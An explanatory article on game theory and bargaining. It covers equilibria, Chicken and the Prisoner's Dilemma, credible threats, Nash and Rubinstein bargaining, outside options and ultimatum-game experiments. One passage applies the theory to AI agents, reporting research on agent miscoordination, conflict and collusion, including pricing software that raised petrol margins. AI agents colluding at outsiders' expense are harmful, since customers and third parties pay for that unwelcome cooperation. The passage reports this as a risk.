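# Negotiation and strategic interaction: incentives, commitments and counter-moves

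## Interdependent choice: games, equilibrium and credible threats

Negotiation is a way for parties who want different things to reach a joint decision when none of them can impose an outcome alone. It is one kind of strategic interaction, a situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. It took shape in the mid-twentieth century, and economists, political scientists and biologists have since applied it to prices, wars and contests between animals.

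Suppose the owner of a workshop would rather keep it than sell for less than 200, and the only interested buyer would pay up to 300. Both know these figures. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so an agreement creates a surplus of 100, and the price only determines how they split it. If the owner expects the buyer to give in at 290, the owner should ask for 290, and if the buyer expects the owner to give in at 210, the buyer should offer 210 and wait. Each side's best choice therefore depends on a guess about what the other will do. If both guess wrong, the sale may fall through, even though many prices would have suited them both.

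Suppose each side secretly writes down how many of the 100 units it wants. If the two demands total 100 or less, each side gets what it asked for; otherwise, neither gets anything. This demand game is a crude model of bargaining because it leaves out the haggling, but it keeps the difficulty that each side's best demand depends on what the other demands.

### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A *player* is any party whose choice affects the outcome: a person, a firm, a state, or an AI agent (a system, today usually built on a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal with limited supervision). A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for every situation in which they might have to move. In the demand game it is a single number. In a game with several moves it includes replies to events that may never happen, and these unused replies matter a great deal. A *payoff* is a number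 for how much a player values an outcome, for whatever reason. When chance plays a part, players compare the average payoffs they can expect. A *mixed* strategy assigns probabilities to the available moves. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) gives the examples of an inspector who audits at random and a poker player who sometimes bluffs.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Holt and Roth test for one by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment. In the demand game, 50 and 50 passes this test, and so does 90 and 10, since a player facing a demand of 90 can get at most 10. Demands of 60 and 60 fail, because either player would rather have asked for 40. Even 100 and 100 passes, because both players get nothing and neither can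 get more by changing only their own demand.

The mathematician John Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. The proof pairs each combination of strategies with the set of combinations in which every player replies to it as well as possible. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem about such pairings guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set of best replies, which makes it an equilibrium.

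Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason to expect real players to reach an equilibrium. If everybody believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, and the forecast would be false. Only an equilibrium forecast can be both generally believed and correct. This argument is good when a game has one equilibrium but much weaker when it has many. The demand game has an equilibrium for each of the 101 ways of splitting 100 units into whole numbers, and the argument gives no reason to expect one rather than another. It also doesn't guarantee that people will reach an equilibrium at all. Holt and Roth report that play converges on equilibrium quickly in some laboratory games, while in others equilibrium remains a poor predictor.

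The other basic standard is efficiency, or the absence of waste. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no available alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off, and the *Pareto frontier* is the set of all such outcomes. A change that helps at least one player and hurts none is a *Pareto improvement*. Every full division of the 100 units is efficient, even 99 and 1, so an efficient outcome need not be fair. Failing to agree on a sale is inefficient. Efficiency and equilibrium are independent standards. Demands of 50 and 50 and demands of 100 and 100 are both equilibria, but the first pair divides all 100 units and the second leads to no sale.

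### Conflict, coordination and mixed motives

In games of pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Game theorists call these games zero-sum, and much of the earliest theory dealt with them. Every outcome of such a game is efficient, so there is nothing to negotiate. Nash observed that in a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, so it hardly matters which one they reach.

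Pure coordination is the opposite extreme, where the players want the same thing and only have to match. Drivers, for example, are equally safe whether everybody keeps left or everybody keeps right. The economist Thomas Schelling tried problems of this kind on students and colleagues. In one version, two people each name a positive whole number and win a prize only if they name the same one. There are infinitely many equilibria, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) reports that most people choose 1. An equilibrium that stands out because of some feature not reflected in the payoffs is a *focal point*. An even split of the 100 units is an obvious candidate in the demand game.

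Nearly all negotiations lie between the two extremes. The owner and the buyer both want a sale but disagree about the price. In these *mixed-motive* games, the players can gain from agreement but compete over how to divide the surplus, and a player who fights too hard for a larger share can destroy it. Two small games illustrate most of the difficulty.

### Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can yield or hold course. In a negotiation, holding course corresponds to insisting on one's own terms, and both players yielding corresponds to a compromise. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

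| | Other yields | Other holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Hold** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player does better to hold if the other yields (4 rather than 3) and to yield if the other holds (2 rather than 0). The game therefore has two equilibria without randomness, in each of which one player holds and the other yields. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields. The compromise, in which both yield and get 3, is efficient but not an equilibrium, because either player would hold if confident that the other would yield.

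The remaining equilibrium is mixed. Let *p* be the probability that the other player holds. Then:

- yielding pays 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p* on average;
- holding pays 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 4 − 4*p* on average.

Holding and yielding give the same expected payoff when *p* = 1/3. If each player holds with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing, so the pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium. Both hold in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of cases. Each player averages 8/3, or about 2.67, less than the 3 each would get if both yielded.

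The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium can stand for each side's uncertainty about what the other will do, so neither side has to randomise deliberately. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses Chicken to describe two countries that must decide whether to mobilise over a disputed territory. It considers the mixed equilibrium more plausible when the countries have no shared understanding of who should give way. Both then mobilise one time in nine, even though neither has made a mistake.

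By the same calculation, improving the loser's payoff makes a clash less likely, a conclusion the Academy draws about war. If yielding to a player who holds gave a payoff of only 1 instead of 2, the balancing probability would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and the chance of a collision from one in nine to one in four. A player who stands to lose badly by giving way is more tempted to gamble. Raising the winner's payoff from 4 to 5 instead would have the same effect.

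### The Prisoner's Dilemma

If giving way alone becomes worse than a collision, holding is best whatever the other side does, and Chicken becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Academy notes that this may happen where a country fears humiliation more than war. The two moves are usually called *cooperate* (giving way) and *defect* (holding).

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
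| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: T = 5 for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection, and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is inefficient because both players would be better off with the 3 they get from mutual cooperation.

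According to Holt and Roth, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that Nash's equilibrium need not predict behaviour well; Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The results of their experiment and many since support Dresher and Flood's doubt, since players often managed to cooperate to some degree. Holt and Roth still think the equilibrium is informative, because it explains why cooperation is hard to maintain where it occurs.

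Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma go wrong in different ways and need different remedies. In Chicken, a player who can convince the other that they will hold gets 4, so both have a reason to look stubborn. Stubbornness gains nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players lack a way to make "I will cooperate if you do" binding.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

Both tables assume that the players move at the same time. In most bargaining, one side acts and the other responds, and the definition of equilibrium then allows too many outcomes. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates this problem with the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a market where another firm, the incumbent, has a monopoly. The entrant moves first. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market or fight by slashing its price. A monopoly earns 300, a shared market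 brings in 100 that the two firms split evenly, a price war earns nothing, and entry costs 10.

| Outcome | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 300 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 40 | 50 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −10 | 0 |

The incumbent would like to announce that it will fight if the entrant enters. Suppose it adopts that strategy and the threat keeps the entrant out. This is a Nash equilibrium because the entrant gets 0 instead of the −10 it would get by entering, while the incumbent gets 300 and loses nothing by planning a fight that never happens.

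Now suppose the entrant enters anyway. The incumbent gets 50 if it shares the market and 0 if it carries out its threat, so it shares. The threat cost the incumbent nothing only as long as nobody tested it. An entrant who thinks one step ahead will see that the incumbent would share, so it will enter and collect 40.

That reasoning, called *backward induction*, begins with what the player making the last decision would choose, takes that choice as given, and moves back one decision at a time to the start of the game. The corresponding refinement of Nash equilibrium is *subgame perfection*. A subgame is the part of a game that starts at one decision, made by a player who knows what has happened so far, and includes everything that can follow. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame. "Enter, and share" meets this test, but "stay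 out, and fight if anyone enters" is not an equilibrium in the subgame that begins after entry. A threat or promise is *credible* if its maker would have reason, or be bound, to carry it out when the time came. Subgame perfection rules out equilibria that depend on threats or promises that are not credible.

Rasmusen's second example, the nuisance lawsuit, suggests that a threat's force depends on whether the threatener would want to carry it out, not on how much it would hurt the target. A plaintiff sues in the hope of a settlement, although going to trial would cost more than the expected award. If the defendant refuses to pay, the plaintiff's best move is to drop the case. The defendant foresees this and refuses, so the plaintiff has no reason to sue. This is true however large the defendant's own legal costs would be.

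These conclusions depend on the strong assumptions that the entrant knows the incumbent's payoffs exactly, that the encounter happens only once, and that the incumbent cannot commit in advance to fighting. If it could, the threat would become credible, the entrant would stay out, and the price war would never take place.

### From Schelling to AI agents

That last possibility was Schelling's main subject. In the 1950s most game theorists worked on "cooperative" models, which assume that players can make binding agreements, and studied how the players would, or should, divide the gains. Nash's bargaining solution is the best-known example. Such models leave out how a player makes a threat or promise believable, and why giving up some of one's own options can be an advantage. Schelling (1980) took up both questions in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Myerson traces the later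 growth of the field largely to this book. In 1964 Reinhard Selten, who introduced subgame perfection a year later, remarked that the cooperative approach assumed away Schelling's questions about commitment.

Schelling was thinking about nuclear powers, firms and families, but the theory makes few assumptions about what the players are, so it can also be applied to AI agents. As people and firms hand tasks to more of these agents, the agents meet one another more often. They can come into conflict even if each is faithful to its own user, because the users may want incompatible things. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which such encounters can fail.

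*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American rule for making way for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian rule, under which drivers move to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Those models are long out of date, and better communication should prevent much of this miscoordination, except where agents have no time to talk.

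*Conflict* is failure among agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier. This includes a collision in Chicken and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a deal is not conflict merely because it is lopsided.

*Collusion* is unwelcome cooperation, typically at the expense of someone outside the game. Two sellers who both keep their prices high have solved their Prisoner's Dilemma, and their customers pay more. Collusion does not require advanced AI or intent. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite findings that its adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

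## What decides who gets how much: disagreement, outside options and patience

In the demand game every full division of the 100 units is an equilibrium, so equilibrium alone can't explain why one workshop sells for 250 and another for 280. Economists long attributed such differences to a vague "bargaining ability", which they did not try to model. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, Nash broke with this tradition by assuming that both players are fully rational and equally skilled. If skill is equal, an unequal deal has to come from the players' situations: what they get without an agreement, what they could get elsewhere, or how long they can wait. All three are sources of *bargaining power*, meaning whatever raises a player's share of the surplus. The theory below assumes at first that players know each other's payoffs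 and options exactly.

### Nash's solution

The *disagreement point* is what each player gets until they agree, or if they never do. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) took this point and the set of possible agreements as given and left out the haggling. He measured outcomes in *utility*, a number that reflects how a player ranks gambles as well as sure things. If someone is indifferent between 40 units for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 100, the utility of 40 is halfway between the utilities of 0 and 100. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

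Nash then asked what any reasonable rule for picking an agreement should satisfy. In modern terms, his conditions are:

- *Efficiency*: the agreement lies on the Pareto frontier.
- *Symmetry*: if the players' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the zero or the unit of a player's utility scale doesn't change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if the players would pick some agreement from a large set, they would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it.

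Only one rule meets all four. If the players' utilities from an agreement are u₁ and u₂, and their disagreement payoffs are d₁ and d₂, they choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

We can prove this by setting both disagreement payoffs to zero and choosing units so that the agreement with the largest product of payoffs gives each player 1. No available agreement can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and (1, 1), with nearly all the weight on (1, 1), would have a product above 1. The available agreements therefore all fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no payoffs add up to more than 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). The original set also contains (1, 1), so by the fourth condition the players choose it there too.

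Suppose that both players value money in proportion to its amount and have 100 units to divide. If neither gets anything without a deal, player 1's share *x* maximises *x*(100 − *x*), which peaks at 50. If player 1 has a disagreement payoff of 20, the product becomes (*x* − 20)(100 − *x*), which peaks at 60. When players value money this way, each gets their disagreement payoff plus half of what the agreement adds. Here it adds 80, so player 1 gets 20 + 40 = 60 and player 2 gets 0 + 40 = 40. A player therefore gains half a unit in the deal for each unit added to their own disagreement payoff or taken off the other player's.

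Attitudes to risk also affect the split. Let player 2's utility be the square root of the money received, so that player 2 would accept a sure sum smaller than the average payoff of an even gamble, and set both disagreement payoffs back to zero. The product *x*√(100 − *x*) is largest when player 1 gets about 67, which leaves player 2 with 33. Although the deal itself involves no risk, player 2's caution reduces their share because it makes the prospect of getting nothing weigh more heavily.

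In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and receives all of Jack's things except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball, even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because he has no better way to compensate Jack. If they could use money, and the same figures stood for money values, the best trade would create a total gain of 18 and each would take 9, which is 3 less than Bill gains by barter.

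Nash called the outcome a "fair bargain", but it is fair only in a limited sense, because a player who can live comfortably without a deal gets a larger share. That is roughly the opposite of what many people mean by fairness. Binmore and colleagues therefore set aside questions about just agreements or good arbitration and treat the solution as a prediction about rational bargainers.

### The disputed axiom

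The first three conditions have attracted little objection, but the fourth is harder to accept. Nash defended it by imagining that the players first agree to rule out some deals they would not have chosen anyway, which should not change their choice. But a deal that nobody chooses may still strengthen a player's bargaining position. Suppose a regulation prevents player 2 from receiving more than 50 of the 100 units, while player 1 may receive any amount. Under Nash's rule the split stays at 50/50, even though 50 is now the most player 2 can receive.

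Adding an option can hurt a player even when it improves what that player could get. Suppose two players can choose among deals with utilities (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), or any lottery over them, and both get zero if they fail to agree. Nash's rule selects (75, 75). Now suppose a deal worth (100, 70) becomes available. Whatever utility player 1 is to receive, player 2 can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. But Nash's rule selects the new deal, and player 2's utility drops from 75 to 70.

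Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. They replaced the disputed condition with *monotonicity*, under which an expansion of this kind can't hurt player 2. Their rule first finds the most each player could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point. It then gives each player the same fraction of their own maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the regulation case, the maximum gains are 100 and 50, so the split is about 67/33, which is two-thirds of each player's maximum. For the partners, the new deal raises both utilities from 75 to about 77.

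The two rules give the same split whenever the players value money in proportion to its amount and can divide the sum however they like, as in the 50/50 and 60/40 examples above. The choice between the rules matters when some deals are closed to one side, when the players differ in their attitude to risk, or when they bargain over things other than money. Neither set of axioms is compelling enough to settle that choice, which is one reason to look at the bargaining process itself.

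### Choosing the threats

The disagreement point can depend on the parties' own choices. A firm can decide how hard it will fight a strike, and a union can decide how long to hold out. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to such cases. Each player first makes a binding announcement of what they will do if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the players then bargain.

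For the second stage, Nash used the demand game, but made the players slightly unsure how much there is to divide in order to get rid of the game's many equilibria. A player who asks for a little more gets a little more if the demands still fit, but slightly raises the chance that they don't, in which case both players get their disagreement payoffs. This added risk is the same whichever player asks for more, but it hurts the player with more to lose more than it hurts the other. That player should lower their demand and the other should raise theirs, until their gains over disagreement are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium in which the players have some chance of agreeing approaches the solution Nash had derived from the axioms.

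When the players are dividing 100 units of money, player 1's share is (100 + d₁ − d₂)/2. Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs, d₁ and d₂, affects the split, so a player can gain by threatening something that hurts both sides, provided it hurts the other side more. If player 1 threatens a lawsuit that would cost 10 units to player 1 and 30 to player 2, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−10, −30), and player 1's share rises from 50 to 60. If player 2 can answer with a threat that would cost 5 units to player 2 and 25 to player 1, the point moves to (−35, −35) and the split returns to 50/50. Neither threat is carried out, but neither player can safely drop theirs, because a player who did so alone would get only 40.

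Nash showed that this game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement. The theory's weakness is its assumption that threats are binding. If they aren't, player 1's threat to sue is no more credible than the incumbent's threat of a price war. Binmore and colleagues stress in their survey that the results are meaningful only if the players can commit themselves in advance. Kalai and Kalai, who later worked on the same class of games, observe that this line of theory has had few applications.

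### Patience

If threats don't bind, the passage of time can still push the players towards a deal, as it does in many negotiations. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. The player who receives a proposal either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes a counter-offer in the next round. There is no last round, and players aren't bound by their earlier offers.

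Players lose by waiting because a share is worth less the later they receive it. A player's *discount factor* δ is the value now of one unit received next round. A player with δ = 0.9 values 1 unit next round the same as 0.9 now, and a more patient player has a δ closer to 1.

Let *x* be the share player 1 keeps when player 1 proposes, and *y* the share player 2 keeps when player 2 proposes. The solution takes three steps.

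1. Player 2 can reject player 1's offer and get *y* a round later, which is worth δ₂*y* now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly δ₂*y*, since less would fail and more would be a gift, and keeps *x* = 1 − δ₂*y*.
2. When player 2 proposes, the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, so *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁*x*), and therefore

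*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and player 2 gets 0.47. Player 1's small advantage comes from going first, because player 2 would have to wait a round to make a counter-offer. If player 1's factor is 0.9 and player 2's is only 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. Patience matters much more here than going first, since the patient player still gets about 0.64 when the impatient one proposes first.

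These steps assumed that each player always makes the same proposal. Avner Shaked and John Sutton gave a neat proof that every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the same result. Suppose both players have the discount factor δ, and let *M* and *m* be the largest and smallest shares that a proposer gets in any such equilibrium. A player who rejects an offer becomes the next proposer and can expect at most δ*M* in present value. They therefore accept anything above that, so the current proposer gets at least 1 − δ*M*. The rejecting player can also expect at least δ*m*, so the current proposer gets at most 1 − δ*m*. The gap between *M* and *m* is therefore no larger than δ times itself, and since δ is below 1, the gap must be zero.

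So a game with no final round has a single subgame perfect outcome, even though any split is a Nash equilibrium. In that outcome, the players agree immediately. The terms still depend on what each player would lose from delay, because both can work out those losses in advance.

#### Frequent offers

The first-mover advantage depends on how long a player must wait to reply. If counter-offers follow within minutes, waiting a round barely reduces the value of a deal, both discount factors approach 1, and it hardly matters who goes first. The split then depends on the ratio of the players' rates of impatience per unit of time, r₁ and r₂, and player 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂). Equally patient players approach an even split, and a player with half the other's rate approaches two-thirds. If the players with factors of 0.9 and 0.8 remain as patient as before but exchange offers ever faster,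 the more patient player's share approaches 0.68, from above if that player makes the first offer and from below otherwise.

That limit connects alternating offers to Nash's axioms. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared two versions of alternating offers. In one, the players dislike waiting. In the other, they don't mind waiting, but each round carries a risk that talks break down for good. In both versions, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the wait between offers or the risk of breakdown per round becomes negligible. If the players differ in patience, the solution maximizes a weighted product of their gains, with more weight on the more patient player's gain.

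The comparison also helps show which payoffs belong in the disagreement point, a practical question that Nash left open. If the pressure to agree comes from delay, they are what the players receive while the talks last. In a strike over wages, for example, they are the strikers' income and the firm's earnings during the strike. If the pressure comes from the risk of a breakdown, they are what each player would have after one.

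Rubinstein's result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. Suppose each player pays a fixed cost per round instead of discounting. Player 1 then gets the whole pie if their cost is even slightly lower than player 2's, but if it is higher, they get only a share equal to player 2's cost of one round. If the costs are equal and small, there are many equilibria, some of which involve real delay. The survey by Binmore and colleagues gives two more cases without a unique outcome. If the players must divide a dollar in whole cents and both have discount factors above 0.99, any division is possible. The same is true when three players must all agree and their discount factor is at least one half. The firmest conclusion is that, in the basic model, a player who becomes more patient never does worse.

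### Why an outside option is not a disagreement payoff

An *outside option* is what a player can take by leaving the negotiation for good. In the alternating-offers model, a better job offer elsewhere does not always raise the wage. Economists modelling wage talks have often implied that it does, by entering the outside option as the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula.

Suppose two equally patient players rapidly exchange offers over how to split 100 units. If neither has an outside option, each gets 50. If player 1 has an outside option worth 30, the split stays at 50/50. Player 1 can threaten to leave unless player 2 concedes more than 50, but player 2 can ignore the threat because player 1 would get only 30 by leaving. If the outside option is worth 60, player 1 would leave rather than accept 50, so player 2 has to offer 60 and the split is 60/40. Player 2 doesn't need to offer more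 because player 1 has no better alternative.

A disagreement payoff of 30 works differently, because player 1 receives it without leaving. It might be income that lasts as long as the talks do, worth 30 in total if they never ended. Player 1 then loses less by holding out at each step, so player 1's refusals are more credible even without a threat to leave. An agreement adds only 70 to what the players already have. They split that equally, so player 1 ends up with 30 plus 35, or 65.

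| Value of player 1's alternative | Player 1's share if it is an outside option | Player 1's share if it is a disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |

In the sale of the workshop, which the owner values at 200 and the buyer at 300, a rival bid of 230 would leave the price at 250, while one of 260 would raise it to 260. An owner who spends effort getting the rival to raise its bid from 210 to 230 gains nothing, at least if everybody knows the bids.

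Abreu and Manea (2025) state the general rule in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* that an outside option changes the usual division only if it is binding, and its owner then gets exactly what it is worth. A similar distinction arises when groups of players can break away together. Vohra and Ray (2025) develop a version of Nash's theory for such games in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*. The Nash product in their version contains only gains over individual disagreement payoffs, and what a coalition could get by itself is a constraint that the agreement must satisfy.

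The principle depends on who can leave, and when. In the standard model, a player can walk out only after rejecting an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Shaked considered players who can leave as soon as the other side rejects their offer, as in a quick telephone trade. A player can then present an offer as final, and the other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others.

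A second difficulty is that alternatives are often negotiations themselves. Abreu and Manea consider a seller facing two buyers, who value the good at 100 and 60, and choosing in each round which of them to talk to. By the outside option principle, a patient seller should sell to the first buyer at a price close to 60. This happens if the players' behaviour never depends on past rounds, but if it can, any price between 50 and 100 is possible. At the low end, the seller nearly always goes back to the buyer with whom talks have just failed, so the buyers hardly compete. At the high end, the first buyer accepts a high price because a refusal would send the seller into a spell of fruitless talks with the second buyer. Abreu and Manea show that the principle holds if both patterns are excluded. Whether excluding them is reasonable depends on the market, and they leave that judgement to whoever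 applies the model.

Laboratory evidence gives mixed support to the principle that an outside option is irrelevant unless its owner would otherwise leave. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested it against the conventional method of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs, and the principle performed well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options together with discount factors, the chance of termination and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the theory's exact predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two situations, behaviour tended to differ more too. The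 theory therefore seems more reliable for predicting how a change in conditions will shift a deal than for predicting its exact terms.

### The ultimatum game

The simplest test reduces the alternating offers to a single round. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so by backward induction the proposer has all the bargaining power and should offer the smallest positive amount possible.

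Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4, according to *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003). Many later experiments have confirmed the pattern. Across 75 results from 37 papers, Oosterbeek and colleagues found an average offer of 40% and an average rejection rate of 16%. *Social preferences across different populations*, which also draws on many experiments, reports that most proposers divide the money equally and most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

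Neither small stakes nor inexperience fully explains why offers are far above zero. The median sum in these experiments was only 10 dollars, and responders reject less often when more money is at stake. But proposers barely react to higher stakes. The share they offered fell by less than 6 percentage points from the smallest sum in the data to the largest, measured relative to national income per head. Experienced proposers offer less than beginners, but still well above zero.

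Offers vary a good deal between places. One study found an average offer of 26% of 160 dollars among Machiguenga men in the Peruvian Amazon, while another found 51% among a small group in Japan. Across regions, Oosterbeek and colleagues detected differences in how responders behaved but not in how proposers did, and standard measures of national culture explained almost none of those differences. Comparisons between single cities are not very reliable. Of two well-known studies, one found higher offers in the United States than in Japan and the other found the reverse.

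Proposers may offer so much because they want to be fair or because they fear rejection. If most responders refuse 20%, a proposer who offers it keeps 80% of the money less than half of the time, for an average of under 40%. An even split gives the proposer 50% whenever the responder accepts it. A proposer could therefore make a generous offer purely out of self-interest.

The *dictator game* helps separate the two motives because the recipient can't refuse. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3%. Compared with the 40% average in ultimatum games, this suggests that fear of rejection adds about 12 points to offers and that much of the rest is generosity or a sense of fairness. The estimate is rough because the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

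Fear of rejection only makes sense if responders really do reject, and money alone can't explain why they would. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people also dislike unequal outcomes. In their model, a responder who gets less than the proposer loses α units of utility for each unit of the difference. Accepting an offer of *s* out of 100 is then worth

*s* − α(100 − 2*s*)

and rejecting it is worth 0. The responder accepts if *s* is at least 100α/(1 + 2α). With α = 0 any offer will do. With α = 1/3 the limit is 20, and with α = 1 it is 33. However large α becomes, the limit stays below 50, so no such responder rejects an even split.

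On this account, the mistake was to assume that the players' payoffs are the same as their earnings, not to use backward induction. A responder with α = 1 prefers nothing to 20 units, so the threat to reject 20 is credible, unlike the incumbent's threat of a price war. Caring about fairness therefore gives the responder bargaining power, even against a proposer who doesn't care about it.

Experiments with losses complicate this explanation. In a typical version, both players start with 10 dollars and must share a loss of 10, and a rejection costs each of them the full 10. The possible final sums are the same as when they divide a gain of 10 starting from nothing. Cochard and Flage pooled 33 studies of shared losses and found that responders demand significantly more than in the usual game, although one might expect them to settle for less because losing money hurts more than failing to gain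 it. Dictators also leave slightly more to their recipients. A dislike of unequal final sums can't explain these differences by itself. Cochard and Flage account for them by letting both the pain of losing and the dislike of inequality grow when people share a loss. Whether the responder becomes tougher or softer then depends on which grows more.

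## Modelling the other side: aims, beliefs and depth of reasoning

In the bargaining theories of Nash and Rubinstein, each player knows what the other wants, and both can reason as far as the problem requires. Real negotiators have to work these things out as they go. The owner of the workshop has *aims*, such as a lowest acceptable price and a preferred date for moving out. The owner also has *beliefs*, some of them about the buyer. An owner who thinks the buyer has found another building will ask for less. The owner also reasons to a certain *depth*, which is how many rounds of "the buyer expects me to expect" the owner goes through before naming a price. A buyer who wants to predict the owner's next move needs to estimate all three.

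The other side's aims, beliefs and depth of reasoning are hard to tell apart, because different causes can produce the same behaviour. A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game may be confused or may dislike the unequal split. A patient explanation might persuade the responder to accept, but only if confusion was the reason for the refusal.

### What offers and refusals reveal

Suppose the buyer, who would pay up to 300, doesn't know the owner's *reserve price*, the lowest price the owner would accept. The buyer thinks 200 and 260 equally likely, offers 230, and the owner refuses. An owner with a reserve price of 260 was bound to refuse. An owner with a reserve price of 200 might also refuse in the hope of more, and the buyer puts the chance of that at 40%. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how strongly it predicted the refusal:

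P(260 | refusal) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

The buyer now has one last offer, which the owner accepts if it meets the reserve price. Offering 260 is sure to succeed and gains the buyer 40. Offering 200 gains 100, but only if the reserve price is 200. The low offer was worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average before the refusal, more than the sure 40, but it is now worth only about 29, so the buyer should offer 260.

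An owner with a reserve price of 200 who foresees this has a good reason to refuse 230. If the buyer thinks that such an owner would refuse 90% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of the high reserve price only to 0.53. The low offer is then still worth about 47, and the buyer should stick to 200. So the same refusal can justify a concession of 60 or none, depending on how the buyer thinks the owner reasons. The equilibrium theory of private information can be used to calculate how often an owner would bluff.

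When a deal covers several issues, offers also reveal priorities. An owner who gives way on the moving date but not on the price probably cares more about the price. Negotiation software can list the other side's possible priorities and raise the probability of those that would make its offers look like gradual concessions. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) cites work that had applied Bayesian learning to bargaining over several issues by 2008. Such estimates allow trades like Bill and Jack's, in which each side gives up what it values less.

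### Levels of reasoning

Economists have studied depth of reasoning mostly with a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so nobody has a reason to name a higher number. If everybody sees that, nobody has a reason to go above 44.4, and each further step of this reasoning lowers the limit by another third. The only Nash equilibrium is for everybody to choose 0.

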